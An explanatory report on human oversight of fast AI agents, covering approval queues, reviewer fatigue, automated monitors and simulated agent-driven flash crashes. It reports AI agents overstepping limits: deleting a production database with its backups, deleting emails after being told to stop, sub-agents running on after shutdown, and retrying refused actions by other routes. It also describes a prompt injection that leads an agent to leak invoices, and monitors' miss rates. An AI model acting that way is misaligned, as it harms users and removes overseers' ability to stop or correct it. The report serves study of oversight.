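Very large teams probably work by keeping most pairs of agents out of contact. Among 10,000 agents there are about 50 million possible pairs, so if each of the 2.7 million Navier–Stokes messages had a single recipient, at most about 5% of the pairs ever exchanged one. The agents also could not have followed everything their colleagues wrote, because at 410,000 tokens a second, the group's output would fill a model's input of a million tokens in under three seconds. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, divided hundreds of agents into planners, workers and judges to keep a long project on track (Fortune, 2026). Brown thinks there is not yet good science on teams of 10,000.

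### Which thresholds parallel agents cross

Agents working in parallel easily produce text faster than people can read it, whether or not the agents communicate with each other. Coordination problems do not weaken this conclusion, because an inefficient team produces more text for the same result.

Slow agents do not cross the reaction threshold just by being numerous, since each exchange still takes seconds or minutes. The exception is when many of them act on a shared resource. Suppose a thousand purchasing agents are watching one supplier, which puts 500 desks on sale at half price. If each agent needs one model step to order a desk, and half of them finish within the median time of 8.3 seconds, the desks are gone by then. A person could press a button in that time but would hardly have time to work out that the price was a typing error.

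Many slow agents can therefore cross the intervention threshold together if they respond to the same event and their actions are binding. They can also cross it more gradually if a harmful action stays hidden in unread text until it is too late to undo. Neither happened with the Navier–Stokes proof, because the agents worked separately from the outside world and nobody had to accept the result before checking it. The desk supplier could protect itself by waiting an hour before confirming each order. Buyers who expect to wait days for delivery would barely notice, and the delay would work equally well against ten agents or 10,000.

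## When can a supervisor no longer read or intervene in time?

An hour's wait before each order would help the desk supplier only if somebody noticed the pricing error within that hour and did something about it. Agents stay short of the intervention threshold as long as

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to irreversible harm

Suppose a sales manager checks new orders every half hour. In the worst case, a wrong price goes up just after a check, and the manager takes 30 minutes to notice it, ten to work out that it was a typing error, five to decide whether to honour the orders, and one to cancel them. That adds up to 46 minutes, which is soon enough to cancel every order before it becomes binding. With hourly checks, the total would be 76 minutes, and the first orders would already be binding.

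Understanding what agents did can take much longer than ten minutes. Platformer reports that three outside investigators spent six days working out what had happened in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI agents and the AI company Hugging Face. It took them that long even with heavy use of AI in the analysis, according to Semafor.

A supervisor's attempt to intervene can also fail. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher's agent began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Gradient Institute for the Australian government, warn that sub-agents may keep running after someone shuts down the agent that started them. They also describe a public experiment in which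 four agents spent four days looking for a mailing list that one of them had made up, while people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

Sometimes a supervisor has almost no time to intervene. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a car rental platform, along with its backups. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the agent ran into a problem with its login details during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Thirty hours later, the company's founder was still restoring service. Nobody could have intervened between the command and the loss, so a person could have helped only by checking the command before it ran.

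### Approval as a queue

An agent that has to ask first does nothing until someone answers. The supervisor no longer has to be quick, but the company needs enough supervisors:

reviewers needed = requests per hour × review time in hours

A hundred agents that each send a request every five minutes produce 1,200 requests an hour. At 30 seconds per request, ten people would have to review without pause to keep up. Even ten would be too few in practice, because requests arrive unevenly and time lost when few arrive cannot be made up later. Under a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying review times, eleven reviewers would keep the average wait to about 20 seconds, and twelve would cut it to 7.

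With fewer reviewers, the agents slow down. Five people can together answer ten requests a minute, so each of the hundred agents would get an answer only every ten minutes. A strict approval rule therefore holds agents to a human pace, however fast their chips are. Reviewers could instead work faster, but one person handling all 1,200 requests would have three seconds for each, long enough to read about twelve words.

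Thirty seconds is a realistic time for a person to review an agent's request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user tells the agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and only the earlier steps reveal what the report contains.

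Four groups of 20 people saw different amounts of information. The third column below applies each group's median review time to the hundred agents.

| What reviewers saw | Median time (s) | Reviewers needed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 | 5.4 | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact details of the action | 23.4 | 7.8 | 43.3% | 90.0% |
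| Details, user's instructions and full history | 38.6 | 12.9 | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| Same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 33.2 | 11.1 | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Better information roughly halved the number of unsafe approvals but doubled the staff required. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although each person made only twelve decisions and half the requests were unsafe. Someone who had already approved hundreds of harmless requests that day would probably do worse.

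### What supervisors do

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they look harder at a whole plan than at a single command. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a plan still cannot catch a wrong detail in a later step, and that someone shown every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

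Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 people for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces manual approval. But the decline over a session is hard to explain that way and is consistent with fatigue.

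Many people stop reviewing agents' actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

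Setting rules in advance did not solve the problem in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or blocked each action individually. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions that participants blocked was 20 percentage points lower with rules than without. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

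As users gain experience, they move from approving an agent's actions to interrupting them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. Over the same period, the share of turns (from when the agent starts working to when it stops) that they interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that supervisors need to be able to step in when it matters, without approving everything.

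The interruptions are weaker evidence of good supervision than they appear. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or correct the agent (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found it slow, stuck or excessive. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Users can interrupt only while the agent is still working, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so someone who looked away for a minute could easily miss all of it.

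Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface for checking the work of agents that operate a computer. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their final judgements.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

The studies so far measure how people perform during a session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a broader claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that current agents undermine it.

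They argue that users must do their own work while also checking each step for errors, following a long plan and foreseeing side effects. The agent produces more than anyone can review, so people fall back on rules of thumb, such as trusting fluent explanations. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) likewise criticises OpenAI's assurance that users are "always in control" because its agent asks permission before important actions.

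The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking and loss of skill. They add that newcomers who rely on agents may never learn the work well enough to judge it.

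The last step is a feedback loop, because developers use people's approvals to measure success when they evaluate and train agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful review even harder. An agent might also learn which failures reviewers tend to miss.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue, at least within a session. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes largely from other kinds of automation, self-reports and early studies of tasks such as essay writing, rather than from studies of people who have supervised agents for years. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

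They also answer three objections. They doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. They agree that better tools would help, but say that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long shift. They reject the idea that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, partly because training on the approvals of tired reviewers would reward the wrong behaviour. The first reply is the least convincing, since Anthropic's experienced users did change how they supervised, though nobody has shown whether the new approach catches more errors.

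Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, ask them what assumption an approval rests on, and group related actions so that people can judge them together. They suggest that employers schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly do the work without AI, and assign approvals to people who don't benefit from the result. Employers could also plant errors and check who catches them, as Anthropic in effect did, though Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance.

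Some of these remedies add a lot of reviewing time. A question that added 15 seconds to each review would raise the number of reviewers needed for the hundred agents from ten to fifteen. Grouping could reduce reviewing time. If each agent submitted one batch an hour and each batch took three minutes to check, five reviewers would be enough. But the agents would have to hold their finished work for up to an hour, which suits code changes better than price negotiations.

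### What changes when agents deal with each other

Interaction between agents makes each part of the supervisor's job harder. Reid and colleagues examine four practices that come under strain:

- Attribution means tracing a result to the agent or person that caused it. With several agents, the record is spread over many conversations, and sometimes no single step was wrong.
- Authorisation means making sure that an agent has permission to act. An agent that lacks permission can pass its request to one that has it, and the second agent may treat the request as approved.
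- Oversight means seeing what agents do and being able to step in. The number of actions and messages grows with the number of agents, while the reasoning behind a decision is scattered among them.
- Evaluation means testing whether a system is fit for use. Agents that are safe individually can still behave badly together.

Suppose the office manager's purchasing agent may spend up to £5,000 but passes a £9,000 bill to a finance agent, which has no such limit. If the finance agent treats the bill as approved by the manager, nobody sees an approval request. When the manager finds the payment, someone has to compare both agents' records to learn how it happened, so understanding it takes longer. If the supplier's agent has already shipped the goods, the manager cannot shut that agent down and has to call the supplier. Reid and colleagues make the general point that a company can no longer control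 the whole system once its agents deal with another company's.

Much of this is a warning about the future, since Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connect agents on purpose, apart from coding tools that start their own helpers. Their main remedy for overloaded reviewers is to set a maximum workload per person. If requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause the less important agents or bring in more reviewers. That way, a growing backlog slows the agents before it makes reviewers rush.

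In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, argues that a person can keep watch over only a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten", and that governments should outlaw large swarms. He gives no calculation for the figure, but it happens to match the queue example, where one reviewer can handle ten agents that each need 30 seconds every five minutes. The match depends on those two numbers. If each agent instead needed three minutes once an hour, which is half as much time, one reviewer could handle twenty.

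Davenport also says that no group of people could follow more agents than that. This seems too strong for agents that work separately, because a company can divide them among reviewers. The claim is more persuasive when the agents affect one another. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so ten reviewers who each watch a different ten agents would together see only 450 of the 4,950 pairs. But a limit on the number of agents would also have ruled out the Navier–Stokes run, whose result a computer could check. A regulator can easily count agents, but the count is a poor measure of how much damage they could do before anyone stops them.

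### Reviewing less, and protecting the rest

Others reply that people can keep useful control without reading or approving everything. They propose reviewing a sample, making actions reversible, limiting what agents can spend, or having software do the monitoring.

If a company samples 5% of its 1,200 hourly requests, one person can review the resulting 60 in half an hour. But even if the reviewer recognises three quarters of the bad requests they see, as in Hossain's best group, the chance of catching any particular one is under 4%. If a fault repeats, the chance of catching it at least once rises to just over half after 20 occurrences and about 90% after 60. Sampling therefore lets people estimate how often agents go wrong and correct recurring faults, but it is very unlikely to stop a single serious mistake.

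**Reversible actions** give people more time to intervene. The desk supplier's waiting period does this, and a database company could do the same by keeping deleted files for a week. Reviewers can then concentrate on actions that cannot be undone, as Reid and colleagues recommend. There may be few of these, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models took through its public interface were irreversible. At that rate, the hundred agents would make about ten irreversible requests an hour, and one person could spend several minutes on each. The number would probably be higher, because agents tend to ask permission for their riskier actions, and nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo.

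This approach keeps human judgement for the decisions that most need it, but some harm will happen before people repair it, and business partners have to wait before they can rely on a deal. It also depends on correctly identifying which actions can be undone. In Hossain's example, copying the invoices was reversible but sending them was not. PocketOS's backups should have made a deletion reversible, but the agent deleted them too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can undo an action. Repair also takes judgement. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 comparisons between ways of repairing harm and found that people's preferences depended on the situation.

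Spending limits work at any speed, because the payment software refuses the transaction without waiting for a person. Market circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp price move, also act automatically. If each of a hundred agents can spend £500 a day, the company can lose at most £50,000 a day on purchases, however fast the agents buy. Reid and colleagues suggest similar caps on the number of sub-agents, how often they can call other software and how long they can run. Willison favours limits on which data and tools an agent can reach.

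With limits, people decide in advance how much they are prepared to lose, but they no longer judge individual purchases. An agent can waste its whole allowance on the wrong chairs, and a budget doesn't stop it from leaking a customer list. Separate limits also don't control combined effects, since each of the thousand agents that rushed to buy half-price desks could have stayed well within its own budget. Someone also has to set the limits firmly, and Yan's participants mostly preferred to put off that decision.

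**Automated monitoring** is the only one of the four that can examine every action as it happens. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second program checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. The human testers caught only six that it would have allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 89.6%. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where each file's contents came from. It detected 89.2% of violations in their tests. When it could block actions, it cut the share of unsafe actions that took effect from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

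These monitors do better than a tired person who clicks through prompts, but their errors add up. If one in 10,000 of the hundred agents' requests were dangerous, there would be nearly three a day. A monitor that misses 11% would let one through about every three days, while reviewers like Anthropic's testers would let through two or three a day. Willison accepts that automated checks are better than constantly asking people for approval, but wants more independent evidence that they can withstand deliberate attacks. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, the monitor still missed 7% of synthetic attacks after Anthropic strengthened it.

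A monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agents. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A monitor built on a different model should help but would not eliminate the problem. Blocking an action also doesn't always stop the agent from trying. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, then saw the agent try another approach and could not tell whether it was still staying within the boundary.

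People who rely on a monitor still control its rules and decide the cases it passes to them. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after its monitor blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. But these supervisors no longer see first-hand what the agents are doing, which makes it harder to tell when the monitor is wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

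## Will financial markets get there first?

Financial markets long ago stopped relying on people to approve each order. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within a tiny fraction of a second, under limits that people set in advance. Language-model agents that trade are therefore joining a system that already runs faster than people can react. They are much too slow to compete with the fastest traders, but they can still help cause a crash.

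### How fast markets already are

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) collected typical response times for several kinds of trading and timed one language-model system themselves.

| Kind of trading | Response time |
|---|---|
| High-frequency | Under 0.1 milliseconds |
| Other algorithmic trading | Under 100 milliseconds |
| Trading within the day | About 1 second |
| Daily trading | About 10 seconds |
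| TradingAgents | Over 240 seconds |

TradingAgents is a popular open-source system in which several copies of a model play analysts, researchers and risk managers, who debate before a trader decides. Its time in the table is the median of five runs in its fastest configuration.

Light travels only about 20 kilometres through optical fibre in a tenth of a millisecond, so high-frequency traders pay to keep their computers in the exchange's data centre. The Taalas chip would generate fewer than two tokens in that time. GPT-5.6 Sol at standard speed takes 18.5 milliseconds to generate one token, long enough for a high-frequency program that responds in a tenth of a millisecond to respond 185 times.

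The best-known failure at these speeds is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, an investment firm started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. Between 2:41 and 2:45 the contracts lost more than 5%, and the fall spread to shares. At its lowest point the market was down about 9%, a loss of nearly $1 trillion, most of which it recovered within the hour.

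*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko and colleagues, 2017) used the record of E-mini trades to show that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. These firms hold only small positions for short periods, so they could not absorb selling on that scale, and they passed many of the contracts among themselves. According to the official investigation, in one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The extra volume made the original program sell faster, because its selling rate was tied to trading volume.

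At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and contract prices began to recover, although some individual shares kept falling for several minutes. The pause was shorter than the 8.3 seconds that typically separate two model requests on the platform Zheng and colleagues studied, so a language-model agent could have missed it.

### Where slower agents could matter

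Some market events last long enough for a language model to take part. In 2000, a fake press release about Emulex, an American technology company, wiped out $2.2 billion of its value in 16 minutes. In 2013, a false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account erased $136 billion within minutes, which Wang and Saxena attribute to automated systems that acted on a single unverified headline. The OpenAI models that Lin and Wang tested answered in one to three seconds when they did little or no reasoning. An agent that fast could read a press release and sell within the first few seconds of a fall like Emulex's.

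A program that scans headlines for certain words would sell even sooner, but a language model can interpret news nobody wrote a rule for. This ability is most useful when a price takes minutes or hours to adjust, and least useful when the news is a single expected number, such as an inflation figure, which conventional code can read in microseconds.

Portfolio allocation, deciding how much money to keep in each investment, is even slower. An investor who adjusts a portfolio once a week loses almost nothing if the decision takes four minutes. Language models can already work at this pace, but people can too, and they would have time to check each decision.

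### Who lets agents place orders

The clearest evidence of real use comes from small investors. In May 2026 Robinhood, an American broker, let its nearly 30 million customers connect their own agents to its trading platform, with spending controls and a way to disable an agent instantly (Robinhood, 2026). Customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, according to The Information, which also reports that most of these customers were experimenting and that some used their agents mainly for research.

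By late September more than 150,000 customers had such accounts, and Robinhood (2026) says that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) calls these transactions, but looking up a price also counts as using a tool. That is about 200 uses per customer per day, and few people with small accounts would want to make 200 trades a day.

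The accounts are small. Robinhood said on its October earnings call that they held more than $250 million, out of nearly $400 billion on the platform (金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026, in Chinese). That is less than 0.1% of customers' assets, or about $1,700 per account if the number of accounts had not grown since September.

Robinhood has since built agents into its app, using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By default customers must approve each trade, but they can switch this off. The company has also announced "Loops", standing instructions that an agent repeats around the clock, such as looking for opportunities while the customer sleeps. An overnight strategy is little use if every order waits until morning for approval, so Loops will give customers a reason to switch approval off. Loops will also lengthen the time it takes to notice a mistake from minutes to hours.

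The brokers eToro and Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase let customers connect agents too. Crypto markets suit agents in some ways, since they never close and software can reach them directly, but they leave little room for error. Wang and Saxena note that transfers are final, that blocks of transactions confirm within seconds, and that some bots react within a single block to get ahead of other people's trades. There is less public evidence about how much money agents control in crypto than at Robinhood.

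Professional firms disclose little about how they trade, and heavy use of agents doesn't prove that the agents place orders. The 10,000 agents that Third Moment reportedly runs could all be doing research. Many published designs don't trade. Some only search for *alphas*, signals that help predict prices, and leave people or other programs to act on them. Wang and Saxena examined the code of seven published trading agents and found that none could send an order to a broker. Users would have to add that ability, along with any limits on what the agent may do.

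The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) supports the view that professional use is still limited. The committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, concluded that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that posed a systemic risk. It added that the risks could grow quickly because more firms planned to use it.

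### Four hundred agents and one false headline

Trading agents can affect one another through prices, without a protocol or a shared language. When one agent sells, the price falls, and every other agent that watches the price sees the change. To simulate this, Wang and Saxena first measured how language models trade, then put hundreds of agents that trade the same way into an artificial market.

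In the first stage, three inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each received 108 descriptions of a market, with every description repeated three times. The model owned 300 shares and had to buy, sell or hold. The descriptions varied the stock, its price change over the last five minutes, and whether the position was new or already losing 3%. Half included an unsourced headline that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

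With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case, and Luna sold in 77% of them. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all their shares. Without the headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and its position was losing money, and Gemini often bought after a fall but sometimes sold if its position was already losing money.

The researchers also replayed real hoaxes. All three models sold everything in response to the Emulex press release. When shown the Associated Press tweet, Luna usually did not sell and wrote that the news needed confirmation, while the other two nearly always sold. But Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, compared with 96% when it said "the President". It had apparently memorised the 2013 hoax and did not recognise it in slightly different words.

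The artificial market trades one share with a true value of $100 for an hour. Each second,

price change = price impact × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise

The price impact starts at $0.0004 per share and rises up to fivefold when the market is volatile, because fewer traders are then willing to take the other side. Value traders pull the price back by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar it falls below $100. Someone who sells steadily therefore pushes the price down until the value traders buy as fast as the seller sells:

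fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes (200 a second) should lower the price by $2.50, and in the simulation the price fell by 2.6%. Selling 220,000 shares over five minutes should lower it by $9.17, and the simulated price fell by 9.2%, about as much as in 2010.

Each agent holds 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, the time TradingAgents takes, with the agents' turns spread evenly over the cycle. The researchers ran each setting 50 times and counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

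With no agents, the false headline lowered the price by 0.1%. It caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and all runs with 300 or more. Rates for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these. Four hundred agents together own 120,000 shares, no more than the ordinary seller above, but they sell in blocks of 300 and within four minutes instead of ten. The price fell by 9.6% on average, then recovered as the value traders bought. The agents' owners ended up with 5.2% less than if they had held their shares.

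Crashes also occurred without a headline. When the ordinary seller sold 120,000 shares, DeepSeek agents saw the price fall and sold too, which caused a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 agents and 94% with 300. Gemini agents partly offset the fall by buying, and it took 800 of them to cause a crash in 92% of runs. Luna agents ignored price changes and had no effect. In the larger sale, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%, and 800 deepened it to 23.7%.

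When the 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the price fell further after the larger sale, by 35.9%. The agents saw each other's effect on the price sooner, so more of them sold before the value traders could respond.

### Stopping the agents without asking them

Wang and Saxena then added three protections. The *fast path*, which doesn't call a language model, blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. *Hard limits* cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3%. *Corroboration* stops an agent from acting on a headline until a second source confirms it. They also modelled Limit Up-Limit Down, a rule that US exchanges introduced after the Flash Crash. For large stocks, it keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays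 at the edge of that range for 15 seconds.

The table gives the average lowest point with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Protection | False headline | Ordinary sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | −0.1% | −2.6% | −9.2% |
| None | −9.6% | −6.7% | −17.3% |
| Exchange pause | −8.2% | −6.7% | −12.9% |
| Corroboration | −0.1% | −6.7% | −17.3% |
| Hard limits | −3.6% | −3.3% | −9.2% |
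| Fast path | −1.1% | −2.6% | −9.2% |

The exchange never paused trading in 300 runs with the false headline. Because the agents sold over four minutes, the five-minute average fell along with the price, and the price did not stay at the edge of the range long enough to trigger a pause. A pause rule designed for sudden jumps can fail to trigger during a crash that slower agents cause together.

The hard limits worked because they halted an agent's trading but didn't sell its shares. With a conventional stop-loss, which sells automatically once an agent is down 3%, the share price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each round of forced sales pushed more agents past their own limits. The fast path also sometimes blocks trading for no good reason. In a calm hour, it stopped DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini agents 2.4 times.

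Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs. None describes a way to halt that works without calling the model, and none of the seven with public code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model.

### Would a real market crash like this?

The study's best-supported finding is that the models sell together, since this comes from real model decisions. In a further check, Luna made each agent's decisions live for the ten minutes after the headline, and the market crashed about as often as before.

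The number of agents needed for a crash is much less certain. It depends on how many other people are willing to buy, and the simulated market is thin. The number grows roughly in proportion to the market's depth, so a market five times as deep needs about 1,500 agents. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of a single stock, while the average Robinhood account for an agent has about $1,700 in total. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 is only 1% of the number of Robinhood's agentic accounts, but that many simulated agents would hold $45 million, or 18% of all the money in those accounts. It is hard to imagine so large a share being in one thinly traded stock in 2026, though a smaller share would be enough if the accounts grew.

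Crashes also depend on timing. When each agent had its own decision time, between 60 and 600 seconds, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs after the headline, although 600 still did so in 97%. Real agents vary at least this much, and owners who approve trades by hand would spread the sales out further, but a model that answers in two seconds would shorten the cycle. Mixing the three models made little difference after the headline, because all three sold. In the larger sale, it reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.8%, because Luna didn't sell.

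The simulation leaves out market makers, high-frequency traders and people who might recognise the hoax and buy. Some of them would soften the fall, but high-frequency traders might not, since they did not absorb the selling in the 2010 flash crash.

### Do better models think more alike?

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* that replacing weaker models, which fall for hoaxes, with better ones could make the collective problem worse. They split each trading decision into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between a share's price and its true value, and pushes the price toward that value. The other part may come from recent trends, other people's opinions or habits the model picked up in training.

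If these remaining parts are independent, they cancel out across many agents. If they are correlated, some of the error never cancels:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of agents, σ² the variance of one agent's remaining part, and ρ the average correlation between agents. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't. The researchers measured σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so ρ was about 0.5. With 100 agents, the variance would be 0.0002 if they were independent, but with this much correlation it is about 0.010, nearly 50 times as large.

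To test whether capability matters, they gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared all 21 pairs. The remaining parts were more strongly correlated in pairs of more capable models, measured by general tests unrelated to finance. Having the same developer made no significant difference, which suggests that buying models from several companies would not be enough to make agents disagree.

This evidence is interesting but not strong. The 21 pairs reuse the same seven models, so they are not independent observations, and the usual significance tests make the result look firmer than it is. Weaker models may also give more random answers, which would lower their correlation with anything. The seven models ranged from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the pattern may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

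Ross and colleagues also simulated a market. Its true value starts at $100, jumps to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and drops to $90 after two thirds. In each round,

new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / N

where N is now the number of traders and δ sets how strongly their orders move the price. Some traders are language models, which receive an imprecise estimate of the true value. The others trade at random.

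When the models had accurate information, their similarity helped, and the more models there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. In markets with only models, the average error was $1.33 to $2.10, depending on the model. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments per round claiming that the value estimate was 25% to 30% too high. The pricing error in model-only markets rose to five to seven times that of random traders. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

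The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured obedience. Nobody in the market had both correct information and the freedom to act on it. In a real market, a trader with both could make a lot of money by betting against the agents. The rounds do not correspond to any length of time, so the study shows how agents might move together but not how quickly. The market tests compared only three models, too few to show that more capable ones do more damage.

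Together, the two studies make a good case that agents with the same information can turn a single mistake into a market-wide one, but they are a much weaker guide to how likely this is in practice.

### What financial authorities have said

The Bank of England has been the most outspoken. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) examined AI in the financial system. A year later, after a parliamentary committee accused it of waiting to see what would happen, the Bank replied that it was already running simulations. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that these focus on herding, where many traders do the same thing at once, and on whether it could deepen a sell-off.

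Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden went further in June in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers about how agents are changing markets and payments (Breeden, 2026). The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) explains that the danger she described comes from agents that all respond to the same signal in the same way, even if none behaves irrationally. The Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough. Seers (2026) reported Breeden as saying that those rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and that having a person involved in every action was "unlikely to be realistic".

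A December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which Ross and colleagues cite, warned that firms using similar models may behave more alike and become harder to supervise. In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions among trading agents. FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, said in its 2026 oversight report that autonomous agents need new forms of supervision, according to Wealth Professional's *AI agents can now trade your stocks*.

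These are warnings about what could happen, and the authorities have not identified a crash that language-model agents caused. Rules for conventional trading programs already cover part of the problem. American brokers must block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits, and European firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their open orders at once. But if 400 customers each sell 300 shares at the same time, none of them breaks a credit limit. To catch this, a broker would have to watch its customers' agents as a group.

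### The case for finance, and the case against

Finance suits fast agents because prices, orders and company reports are already in a form that software can read. Exchanges accept orders from programs, and a trader who responds sooner often gets a better price, as agents did in Kang and colleagues' simulated market. An agent can also measure its success in money within minutes. In most other businesses, someone would first have to connect the systems and persuade the other side to accept automated decisions.

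Sceptics argue that financial markets will not get there first, because conventional code will do the fastest work, even if a language model writes it. Such code is also cheaper to run and easier to test. This argument is convincing, and faster chips alone are unlikely to change that, because they will speed up conventional programs too.

It does not apply to the intervention threshold. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the price stays at $100 for four minutes after the false headline, while the agents are deciding, and then reaches its lowest point within minutes. An owner who was watching could disable an agent in seconds, but would first have to see the headline, suspect that it was false and realise that thousands of other agents had read it. Many owners would be at work or asleep.

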